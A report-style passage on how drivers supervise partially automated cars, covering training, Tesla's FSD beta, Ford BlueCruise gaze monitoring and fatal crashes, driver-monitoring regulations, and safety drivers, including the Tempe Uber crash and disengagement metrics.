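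Researchers have studied how training affects drivers' knowledge more than how it affects their glances, and few experiments have followed drivers for long enough to see what lasts. One that did, *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013), followed 51 people through three simulator drives over six weeks. One group received a correct description of the system, another an idealised one that left out its problems, and a third one that included problems that never occurred. People who knew about the real problems in advance did not lose trust when they met them, while those given the idealised description trusted the system less and less.

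In a follow-up on real roads, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 people drove the same route ten times in a car with adaptive cruise control. Limits that the drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. This is a problem for manuals, because the errors that most need teaching are rare ones that drivers won't see for themselves. The finding also suggests that training should be repeated at intervals (the Chinese standard's repeated confirmation is a weak form of this) or should let people experience a failure in a simulator or on a test track. However, the Volvo test suggested that what drivers learn from one failure might not carry over to another.

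### Customers as beta testers

In October 2020 Tesla began sending some customers a test version of "Full Self-Driving" that could steer through city streets. Other companies used paid, trained safety drivers to supervise unfinished software. According to Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech*, Elon Musk called the first recipients "expert and careful drivers". A message in the car warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them not to become complacent.

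Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, non-profits and academics, called it dangerous to have untrained consumers validate such software on public roads. PAVE's members included companies developing self-driving cars, so it had a stake in the issue. NHTSA said it would monitor the technology and act against unreasonable risks.

Tesla released the next major version, beta 9, in July 2021, and Musk asked drivers to "please be paranoid". In Consumer Reports' *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, Jake Fisher, who runs the magazine's car testing, objected that customers were paying to be test engineers without adequate protection. Bryan Reimer of MIT added that drivers at least knew they were taking a risk, while pedestrians and cyclists had not consented to one. Fisher and his colleagues had not yet driven the new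 version and were judging it from owners' videos, which may not be typical, but their objection to the missing safeguards doesn't depend on the videos. Tesla did not respond to the magazine.

That autumn Tesla opened the test, which had about 2,000 participants, to owners with a high enough driving score. *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving* lists what went into the score:

- forward collision warnings per 1,000 miles
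- hard braking
- aggressive turning
- following too closely
- occasions when the car switched its automation off because the driver wasn't paying attention

An owner had to keep the score up for a week. Four of its five measures describe how a person drives, and only the last concerns supervision. A smooth and patient driver may still be poor at supervising software for an hour. The score may have kept reckless people out, although it is not hard for someone who wants access to drive well for a week. It did not teach the remaining drivers where the software was likely to fail.

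William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, argued in *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) that Tesla had presented the beta as a step towards a car that drives itself. If so, Tesla was testing a prototype of higher automation, even with a person supervising, and the rules for such tests, including those on trained test drivers, should apply.

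Tesla defended the software as Level 2. The company told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020 that the driver remained responsible, and that it expected the finished city-streets feature to be Level 2 as well. This was hard to reconcile with the product's name and Musk's public promises. Under SAE's definition, the correct level depends on what Tesla intended, but an owner at a junction had to catch the same errors, with the same amount of training, whichever level was correct.

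Tesla dropped the score requirement in November 2022 and opened the beta to any North American customer who had paid for it. In 2024 it replaced "Beta" in the name with "Supervised", and Musk told staff to take North American buyers on a short demonstration ride before handing over the car. American owners now need only a subscription, with no course or test. A demonstration that goes well shows buyers how to switch the system on and that it works, but teaches them little about how it fails.

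### When an update changes the car

What an owner learns from a class or a year of commuting applies to the software installed at the time. An update may fix a mistake the driver had learned to expect, which does little harm. It can also introduce a mistake on a road where the car has always driven well, making the driver's experience there misleading.

The commuter in an earlier example needed ten error-free days of driving to become confident in the car. If an update could have made the car either better or worse, that record is poor evidence about the new version, and the commuter ought to start again. With monthly updates, the commuter would spend about half of all working days relearning the car. Few people are likely to do this, particularly if the car updates overnight and looks the same in the morning.

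Regulators track a car's software more closely than they track what drivers know about it. UNECE rules require manufacturers to link each approval to a software identification number, so authorities can tell which version they approved, but they do not require owners to learn about a new version before using it. California's notice is also required when an update adds a partial automation feature, but not when an update changes how an existing feature behaves.

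City News Service quotes Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association as saying that China will require safety validation, including road tests, before manufacturers release updates that affect automated driving control. The requirement should prevent some bad updates, but drivers won't learn from it that an update has changed how their car takes a familiar roundabout.

Frequent updates also affect what drivers should be taught. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared lessons about a system's limits with lessons about the driver's responsibility, and their title gives the conclusion: *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*. A list of limits goes out of date and can never be complete, while the instruction to watch everything still applies after any update. But owners already get that instruction from the manual and the screen, and it doesn't help them judge when their attention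 is most needed during long, uneventful driving.

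## How cars check whether the driver is attentive

Drivers can ignore instructions to watch the road, so carmakers also install driver monitoring systems. Current systems are fairly good at detecting one long look away from the road, but they can miss a series of short ones.

### Hands, eyes and timers

The older method, used in the Mach-E's hands-required mode, relies on a sensor that measures torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. Torque is a poor guide to attention because a hand can rest on the wheel too lightly to register, and a driver with a firm grip may be looking away from the road. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip that ended in the 2016 Williston crash, and the sensor detected torque for 25 seconds of that time. These figures don't show where the driver was looking.

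The newer method uses a camera pointed at the driver's face. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, it works like this while BlueCruise is on:

1. Software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze from the eyes and head.
2. It assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the centre screen or a footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
3. A timer runs while the gaze is anywhere else. It returns to zero when the software detects a look at the windscreen of at least 0.2 seconds.
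4. After five seconds, the car shows a message and sounds a chime. (If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the message comes first and the chime follows three seconds later.)
5. If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel.
6. As a last resort the car brakes, either to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

Some manufacturers add a lockout, which stops an inattentive driver from using the automation for the rest of the trip or for longer.

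A camera is better than a steering-torque sensor because it measures something closer to supervision. But the software still has to infer attention from where the eyes point, which doesn't reliably show what the driver is thinking about. In the Volvo experiment, almost all the drivers who crashed were looking at the road, so even a perfect gaze monitor would have alerted hardly any of them.

Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature looks for signs of drowsiness in the driver's steering, so it doesn't work when BlueCruise is steering.

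### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

The driver who hit the stationary Honda in San Antonio was 44 and had driven his Mach-E nearly 12,000 miles since buying it new. The NTSB judged that he understood BlueCruise. He had left a friend's house about half an hour earlier to drive home to Houston, and the centre screen showed directions to a charging station. It was 9:48 p.m., and the road was dry, lit and straight, with little traffic. The Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

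The monitor alerted the Ford driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. When the second alert sounded, the Honda was about 267 metres ahead. A driver who then kept his eyes on the road would have had time to stop or change lanes.

Instead, the last five seconds went as follows:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s |
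| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second out of five, according to the glances listed in the NTSB report, though another passage of the report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds. Each look reset the timer, and the system gave no alert during those five seconds. It classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

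A limit on single glances would not have caught him either, because all three of his were shorter than the two-second maximum recommended in NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for in-car screens. The problem was that he spent too little time looking at the road between glances.

Experiments that the NTSB cites suggest why such brief looks are not enough. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) found that people watching short clips of road scenes missed 57% of the sudden and obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained a hazard. Horrey and Wickens (2007) had people drive a simulator manually while looking at a display inside the car. Drivers took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard after looking at the display for more than 1.6 seconds, and 1.5 seconds after looking at it for less than 1.1 seconds. The driver in San Antonio told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He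 may well have believed it when he later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted by the screen and relied too much on the automation. It estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It got that range by adding the last four seconds to two earlier looks of five to eight seconds each. But the first of those looks ended 29 seconds before the crash, so nearly all of it fell outside the 30 seconds. The car recorded 10 to 13 seconds of looking away in that period, and he may have looked away at other moments that it did not record.

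### A timer that adds up short glances

A monitor can also add up the time a driver spends looking away from the road. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their star ratings, tests for this. According to the NTSB's summary of the 2025 protocol, a monitor must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

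Whether that would have helped in San Antonio depends on what the driver did in the stretches the car did not record, and above all on whether he ever looked at the road for two seconds without a break. The table below counts only the recorded time he spent looking away, so the real total may have reached ten seconds earlier than it shows.

| Two-second looks at the road | If each alert followed 5 s away | If each alert followed 8 s away |
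|---|---|---|
| None | Alert 8 s before impact | Alert 14 s before impact |
| One, between the two alerts | No alert (total reaches 9 s) | Alert 2.6 s before impact |
| One after each alert | No alert (total reaches 4 s) | No alert (total reaches 4 s) |

In the top left case, the running total reaches ten seconds just as Ford's second alert sounded, so it would have warned the driver no earlier. But a glimpse of 0.2 seconds was enough for Ford's timer, whereas a monitor that kept sounding until the driver had watched the road for two full seconds would have kept his eyes on a lane with a stopped car in it.

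An alert 2.6 seconds before impact would have left the driver 87 metres to respond. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as a dry road allows would still have hit the Honda, but at about 45 mph instead of 75.

The bottom row shows the limit of the method. If he had taken one good look at the road after each alert, the count would have restarted both times, and the final five seconds would have looked harmless. If he had instead been glancing at the screen throughout as he did at the end, with his eyes off the road 80% of the time, the total would have reached ten seconds every 12.5 seconds. A running total is better at catching a steady habit of divided attention than a single lapse that begins six seconds before a hazard.

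Even careful drivers look away from the windscreen to check their mirrors and look over their shoulders. If these checks take three seconds in every 30, drivers have only seven left before an alert. Designers who don't allow for this will annoy the people who are supervising properly.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was going north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The driver of a car ahead of the Mach-E swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Mach-E then struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph without braking or steering and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars.

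The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, above the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. The car's monitor alerted her to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash, but classed her as attentive for all of the last five seconds. The NTSB cited her impairment and her speed, and also found that the monitor could class a driver as attentive to the road when the driver was paying attention to something else.

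The car's speed left much less time to react. The NTSB calculated that a driver on the curved road had a clear view of the Elantra's position for at least 524 feet, a distance covered in about five seconds at 71 mph and nearly eight at 45. The Ford had a feature that adjusts its cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and it was evidently off. Even if it had been on, its settings would have allowed up to 65 mph.

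The car's sensors did no better than its driver. They first detected a stationary vehicle at 15 metres, 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence rating of zero on a scale of five, and automatic braking required a rating of five.

### What the investigators asked for, and Ford's reply

In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB asked Ford to make the driver monitors in its new vehicles warn about short glances away from the road that add up, distinguish real attention to the road from attention to other things, and time their alerts to minimize the time drivers spend looking away. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation. It also asked Ford to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to allow less speeding. The NTSB can only recommend these changes, but it requested replies within 90 days.

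A Ford spokesperson told Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. In the fuller statement carried by ArcaMax, Ford also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". That is true of the Ford's driver in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was in the Honda, and police found no sign of intoxication in the man using BlueCruise.

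Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that, before the NTSB finished its investigation, Ford had told NHTSA that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse. Ford also argued that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. Ford is probably right that the safeguards worked as designed, since the timer in San Antonio did exactly what Ford designed it to do. But that doesn't answer the NTSB's criticism, which is of the design itself.

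Both cars ran BlueCruise 1.0. Ford has since reached version 1.4, according to Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. CBT News reports that the board thought the crashes would have happened even with an updated version, but this is not among the board's 20 numbered findings. NHTSA had three open investigations into BlueCruise at the time.

### Whether alerts change what drivers do

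Drivers do respond to alerts. Both Ford drivers looked back at the road after being alerted. It is harder to establish whether drivers then supervise the system any better or only learn which behavior avoids an alert.

The most useful evidence comes from an IIHS study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), in which 14 people each spent about a month driving a Tesla Model 3 with a system that requires hands on the wheel. The NTSB reports that drivers received an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every two and three-quarter minutes at 70 mph. According to IIHS, roughly half of these initial warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, and far fewer warnings escalated after the first week because drivers had learned to respond quickly. IIHS welcomed this as proof that escalating warnings change behaviour, but cautioned that the change did not necessarily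 make drivers more attentive.

When a reminder is wrong half the time, drivers also learn to treat it as a prompt to move the wheel a little rather than a warning that they have stopped watching, and they can move the wheel without thinking about the road at all. The study was small and tested one torque-based system, so it provides little evidence about cameras. With a camera that tracks gaze, drivers at least have to look at the road, which is part of supervising.

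Drivers can also fail to notice an alert. Before launching BlueCruise, Ford ran a trial with General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, and Jacobs reports that 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system switched off. A quarter thought the car would keep steering if the lane markings disappeared. After this and later studies, Ford redesigned its displays and reworded its alerts, and it says these changes cleared up the confusion.

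There is less evidence about lockouts. They could give drivers a reason to care about alerts, since losing the system for a day is more of a nuisance than hearing a chime. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that added more alerts and locked drivers out of the system if they repeatedly failed to show that they were attentive. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. Nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without lockouts, so these crashes don't prove that lockouts fail.

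There are two reasons not to expect too much from lockouts. First, drivers can avoid them by satisfying the monitor without watching the road, so a stricter penalty helps only to the extent that the monitor measures whether they are watching. Second, a locked-out driver who is drowsy or absorbed in a phone can keep driving but must now steer as well, which may make them more alert or may be more dangerous.

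Another approach is to leave the driver more to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), also cited by the NTSB, found that drivers stayed more engaged when the system let them share the steering. The car then stays less precisely centered in its lane, and the driver can feel that its steering needs correcting. This can't work in a hands-free car, and customers may not like paying for a system designed to steer slightly worse. But it doesn't depend on guessing from outside whether the driver is attentive.

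### What regulators and raters require

Requirements differ in what they measure and in whether a carmaker has to meet them:

| | Compulsory? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | No, but needed for a top rating | Alert after 3 s of looking away; detection of 10 s away within 30 s; detection of phone use |
| EU distraction rule | Yes, for all new cars since July 2026 | Gaze monitoring with warnings, in manual driving as well as partial automation |
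| UN Regulation 171 | Yes, for approval of many Level 2 systems | Requests to look at the road or hold the wheel; limits on manoeuvres that the car starts by itself |
| China's new standard | Yes, from 2027 | Alarm when the driver's hands are off the wheel; driver training |
| IIHS | No | Tests of gaze tracking, distraction and resistance to misuse |
| United States | No federal standard | None |

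Ford allows five seconds, compared with Euro NCAP's three. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car travels 67 metres in the two extra seconds. UN Regulation 171, in its original 2024 form, also allowed drivers to look away for up to five seconds before the first request. China's new standard requires an alarm after five seconds with the hands off the wheel, according to the title of 车德钢's column on it. A rule about hands is easier to enforce than one about eyes, but the Volvo drivers who crashed with their hands on the wheel are a reason to doubt that it achieves much alone.

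IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. It rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor, including BlueCruise, and none good. The NTSB nevertheless says that BlueCruise rated favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems at both IIHS and Consumer Reports. It also notes that the two organisations disagreed about some cars. Their scores combine many features, and neither organisation tests how the cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle, so a good score is not evidence that the car will stop for one.

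In 2020, after the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop a driver-monitoring standard together. SAE International never replied. NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that it had enough expertise to write a standard without SAE's help. It presented early research that November but has not proposed a rule. Until it does, American carmakers can decide how long a driver may look away and whether to install a camera.

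### Tesla's case for Europe

UN Regulation 171 does not permit some of what Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does, so Tesla has applied under Article 39, a provision of EU vehicle law for new technology that existing rules don't fit. The company's evidence page lists five exemptions that it wants:

- to let the car start manoeuvres by itself on motorways, without asking for hands on the wheel, as long as a camera can monitor the driver
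- to do the same on other roads
- to let the car start these manoeuvres even when it has detected an inattentive driver or is giving a warning
- to corner harder than the regulation allows
- to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases, to keep up with traffic

The first three exemptions change the role of driver monitoring. The regulation restricts what the car may do next when the driver shows signs of inattention. Under the third exemption, the car would still warn the driver but could change lanes anyway.

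Tesla supports these requests with its own data. The monitor had warned the driver in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America, which Tesla presents as a sign of high attentiveness. Tesla also reports 67% fewer "fatigue events" than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. In its European test cars, more than 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check, such as looking in the mirror, before the car crossed the lane line. Rates of major collisions were 40% to 69% lower than in those manually driven Teslas, depending on the type of road.

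The lane-change figure uses the absence of warnings as its measure of attention, so it can't be more accurate than the monitor. The driver in San Antonio would have passed the same test, because his last alert came eight seconds before the crash, though his car had a different monitor and Tesla's may be stricter. Even if the figure is accurate, 2.5% of the 513 million lane changes, or about 12.8 million, began within seconds of a warning. The third exemption concerns these lane changes.

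The fatigue comparison has a similar weakness, since it is valid only if the detector works equally well whether the driver or the car is steering. The data on mirror checks came from Tesla's engineering fleet, not from owners. That fleet also covered 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system's performance. This is encouraging, but zero such collisions in that distance is compatible with a true rate as high as one in about 264,000 miles.

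Tesla acknowledges that its comparisons separate types of road but do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and it warns against reading them as proof of cause and effect. If owners take over in heavy rain or at awkward junctions, the figures for manual driving will include more of the dangerous miles. The collision rates also measure the car and driver together, so they could be low because drivers supervise well or because the system seldom needs them to. These explanations would call for different rules on monitoring.

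European regulators remain divided over the system, as described earlier, and France's objection is to the driver monitoring itself.

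## Professional safety drivers

The evidence is mixed on whether safety drivers supervise better than owners, although their selection, training, pay and short shifts should help. Safety drivers in China told interviewers that they stay attentive, but a fatal crash in Arizona shows that a trained driver can fail badly.

### Twenty-six safety drivers in China

For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers between March and July 2022. Between them, the drivers had worked for eight Chinese companies. They supervised Level 3 and Level 4 prototypes on city streets. These cars could do most of the driving, but the safety driver had to judge continuously whether the car would handle the situation, and had to take over before anything went wrong.

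The companies looked for long driving experience, quick reactions and good habits. The 26 drivers had driven professionally for an average of 6.8 years, many of them for ride-hailing apps or taxi firms. The companies also preferred younger applicants, though Chu and colleagues found no solid evidence that younger people supervise better.

Training lasted from a few weeks to several months. It began with theory, including how to operate and supervise the car. Trainees then practised under a coach or a senior safety driver, first on a proving ground and later on busy public roads. They also had to pass exams. One interviewee took three and said about half the group failed.

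Safety drivers get far more preparation than owners do, but most companies taught them little about how the technology works. Many interviewees said the theory hardly helped them predict what the car would do. One had learned in training that the radar often misses low objects, but found this hard to act on when an obstacle suddenly appeared. Another said it took about a year to get to know the car.

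Updates caused the same trouble for these professionals as for owners. Engineers told drivers only roughly what a new version would do, and after the first months companies rarely checked whether drivers still understood the car. One interviewee nearly hit an obstacle after a remote engineer had said the car was fixed.

Safety drivers' pay was steady but not high. Companies judged them on mileage, hours and above all accidents, and eight interviewees said that an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal. This gives drivers a strong reason to stay alert, but the study did not compare companies that paid or punished differently, so it can't show whether pay or punishment makes drivers supervise better.

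### An hour at a time

Twenty-four of the 26 drivers said that supervising took much more attention than driving. Few mentioned their attention falling during a drive, and some said it rose. Most of the simulator experiments found the opposite.

Chu and colleagues suggest several explanations. Safety drivers had to take regular breaks and typically drove for no more than an hour at a time. City streets and unreliable prototypes kept them busy, and a mistake could get them fired or injured. As trained professionals, they may also have tried harder.

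The busy streets are more likely than the breaks to be the main reason. In Mishler and Chen's simulated drive, most of the decline occurred within about half an hour, well within one of these drivers' shifts. If the busy streets are the main reason, the same people might do worse on an empty motorway.

It is also possible that attention did fall and the interviewees didn't say so. Chu and colleagues caution that the sensitivity of the work may have kept people from admitting that they had neglected their duty. Others may not have noticed their lapses, because nothing alerts a safety driver whose mind wanders for ten seconds while the car drives correctly.

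*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) used an infrared camera instead of self-report to assess the attention of seven people playing the role of safety driver over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. The camera recorded where each person's head was pointing, and software compared this with the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians at a busy junction. The software classed attention as low in 10 of the 25 cases. The paper also reports that attention gradually fell as people grew more used to the technology and more confident in it.

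This is weak evidence about professionals. The software sorted the cases into two groups by comparing them with each other, so it would have labelled some "low" even if everyone had been watching carefully. It also tracked heads rather than eyes. Unlike professionals, the volunteers had no job at stake.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The best-documented failure by a safety driver occurred in the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash almost second by second. The car, a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own prototype driving system, was on its second lap of a fixed test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. At 9:58 p.m., it was travelling at about 45 mph as Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

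| Time | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s before impact | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 s before | Detects her and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 s before | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds back its braking for one second | Looking down |
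| About 1 s before | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 s before | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s before | Automation switches off | Steers left |
| 0.7 s after | | Brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of how Herzberg had been moving, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car gave no alert during that second because Uber relied on the safety driver to notice an emergency and act. Uber also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever its prototype system was driving.

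The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At 45 mph, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have needed about 53 metres to stop, and so would have had to notice Herzberg about 2.6 seconds before impact. She appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably further than the camera.

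The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB analysed where she looked during the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads:

- She spent 34% of that time looking down towards the phone.
- Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road, one lap earlier.
- In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds.

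The NTSB ruled out the driver's licence, experience and knowledge of the system, as well as fatigue, alcohol and drugs, as factors. It is therefore not obvious that better selection, more instruction or a shorter shift would have helped. She also responded to a warning about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the system signalled that it was switching off. She then switched it back on, and it did not alert her again until the last fifth of a second before the crash.

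The Tempe driver had less to keep her alert than the safety drivers interviewed in China. Uber's cars had already covered her route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it once that evening. The Chinese drivers described unfamiliar faults and unpredictable streets. If that explains the difference in attention, safety drivers will find it harder to pay attention as prototypes improve, as owners do.

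### One person instead of two

According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. Other companies used two, including Cruise, which was then General Motors' self-driving unit. Uber had installed a tablet that simplified monitoring, but the NTSB found that removing the second person put more demands on the remaining one and took away a safeguard.

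In theory, a second observer helps a great deal. In a hypothetical example, if two people each missed 5% of errors independently, both would miss only 0.25%. Real crews would do worse, because darkness affects both people and each may rely on the other to watch. But a second person also makes misconduct harder, since few people would watch a television show for half an hour beside a colleague whose job is to supervise the same car.

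Uber could have discovered the problem without a second person. It had a camera pointed at the safety driver but rarely reviewed how its drivers behaved. If Uber had checked ten random moments from this trip while the car was moving, there was about a 98% chance that at least one would have shown her looking down. One image of a driver looking down proves little, but checking a week of similar trips would have made the habit obvious.

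The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against overreliance, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Fortune reports that Uber's test unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

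Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### When to take over

Companies also decide how long a safety driver should wait before stepping in, and Chu and colleagues found two opposing policies. One interviewee's company wanted its drivers to be less sensitive, because a driver who takes over at the first doubt never finds out what the car would have done. Another interviewee's manager told drivers to take over as soon as something felt wrong and not to test the car's limits.

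A safety driver who takes over early prevents harm but loses the chance to see how serious the error would have been. Waiting reveals more, but at 45 mph each extra second leaves 20 metres less to stop in, and the delay exposes other road users to a risk they have not agreed to.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by having its drivers take over early and then reconstructing the event in a simulator. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, says in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) that the more sophisticated teams already do this. The result depends on how well the simulator predicts the behaviour of the car and everyone around it, but a wrong prediction doesn't injure anyone.

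Drivers don't always follow the policy. One of Chu's 26 interviewees occasionally let the car behave strangely on an empty road, out of curiosity. In risky situations, 21 preferred to take control even if the car's decision might be right. A company's record of takeovers therefore includes some unnecessary ones and leaves out some errors that the driver saw and allowed.

### Blame and silence

Chinese traffic law held the safety driver responsible for whatever the car did. If the automation broke a traffic rule, the company might cover the fine, but the driver lost the licence points. Two-thirds of the interviewees thought their company's rules on responsibility were unfair as well.

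One interviewee said that a driver who takes over just before a crash may share the blame for causing it, while a driver who doesn't take over has failed at the job. Some companies accepted full responsibility for a collision if the automation was running and nobody had intervened. This policy is meant to protect drivers, but it gives them a reason to keep their hands off the wheel when a crash is imminent. Interviewees said they would intervene anyway, by instinct, but they were describing a hypothetical situation to a stranger and were unlikely to say otherwise.

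A late takeover can also make the crash record misleading. In most of the systems these drivers had used, touching the controls switched the automation off, so a driver who grabbed the wheel too late to help would be in control at impact. This happened in Tempe, where the automation switched off 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber's data were detailed enough that nobody could mistake the driver's last movement for the cause, but a log that noted only who was in control at impact would have listed the driver.

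The cars recorded takeovers automatically, so drivers could not easily hide them, but they kept their questions and suspicions to themselves. One avoided asking a manager about simple problems for fear of seeming incompetent. Another waited to be certain before suggesting what might be wrong with the car, because "I'm not a professional engineer". These drivers may notice a pattern that an automatic log won't contain, such as the car hesitating at a particular kind of junction, long before it leads to a takeover.

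Reporting a problem did not always get it fixed. One interviewee had reported the same fault at the same junction several times, and nothing had changed. Another liked seeing reported problems disappear within days. Interviews can't show how often each outcome occurs, but a company that wants its drivers to keep reporting has good reason to tell them what happened to their reports.

### What a disengagement count rewards

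For years, California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report every disengagement. Journalists and investors divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and used the result to rank the companies.

The disengagement rate depends on the safety driver as well as the car. Suppose, to use invented figures, that in 10,000 miles a prototype makes five clear errors and also has 45 borderline moments, such as passing a cyclist rather closely. A cautious driver takes over all 50 times, or once every 200 miles. A driver who lets the borderline moments go takes over five times, or once every 2,000 miles, which makes the same software look ten times better. If one borderline moment in 100 would end in a collision without a takeover, letting them go leads to about one collision every 22,000 miles.

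In *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020), Philip Koopman argued that competition would create pressure to let borderline behaviour pass, though he didn't accuse companies of deliberately manipulating their disengagement counts. In one of his hypothetical cases, a safety driver lets the car run a red light late at night because the road is empty and the company wants a low count.

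Koopman also objected that companies could improve their disengagement rates by driving easy miles. A company could circle an empty block at four in the morning and report an excellent rate, while one that had just started testing in rain would appear to have gotten worse. Some companies also reported only the disengagements they thought should count, which Koopman feared would lead to under-reporting. For example, if a company counted a takeover only when a simulation showed that the car would have hit something, it would leave out a case where the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch. Koopman urged California to drop disengagement reports and instead ask companies about the safety of their testing, including crashes.

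People start most disengagements, which makes his objection more serious. Two earlier analyses of the Californian data, summarised in *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025), found that human drivers initiated 75% of 159,840 disengagements between 2014 and 2018, and an average of 86% of 5,731 in 2022 and 2023. The 2025 study found that companies were reporting fewer disengagements while driving further. It suggested that this may reflect better technology, but warned that companies test in different conditions and report inconsistently. Reported disengagements would also fall if safety drivers waited longer before taking over.

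There is much less evidence that companies respond to this incentive. Koopman's cases are hypothetical. According to the interviewee, the Chinese company asked its drivers to hold back so that it could learn about the car, not to improve a published figure.

Templeton views the drivers themselves more favourably. He thinks California's safety-driver system works very well, since prototypes make mistakes, as everyone expects, and the drivers prevent those mistakes from endangering the public. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had reported 23 collisions in San Francisco, all minor, in a year when it drove 2.7 million miles. That is about one every 117,000 miles, close to his rough estimate of one minor bump every 100,000 miles for ordinary drivers.

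This is good evidence that testing with a safety driver can be about as safe as ordinary driving. But like Tesla's collision rates, the figure measures the car and driver together, so it doesn't show what share of errors the drivers caught. Waymo also declined to say whether it was at fault in any of the collisions.

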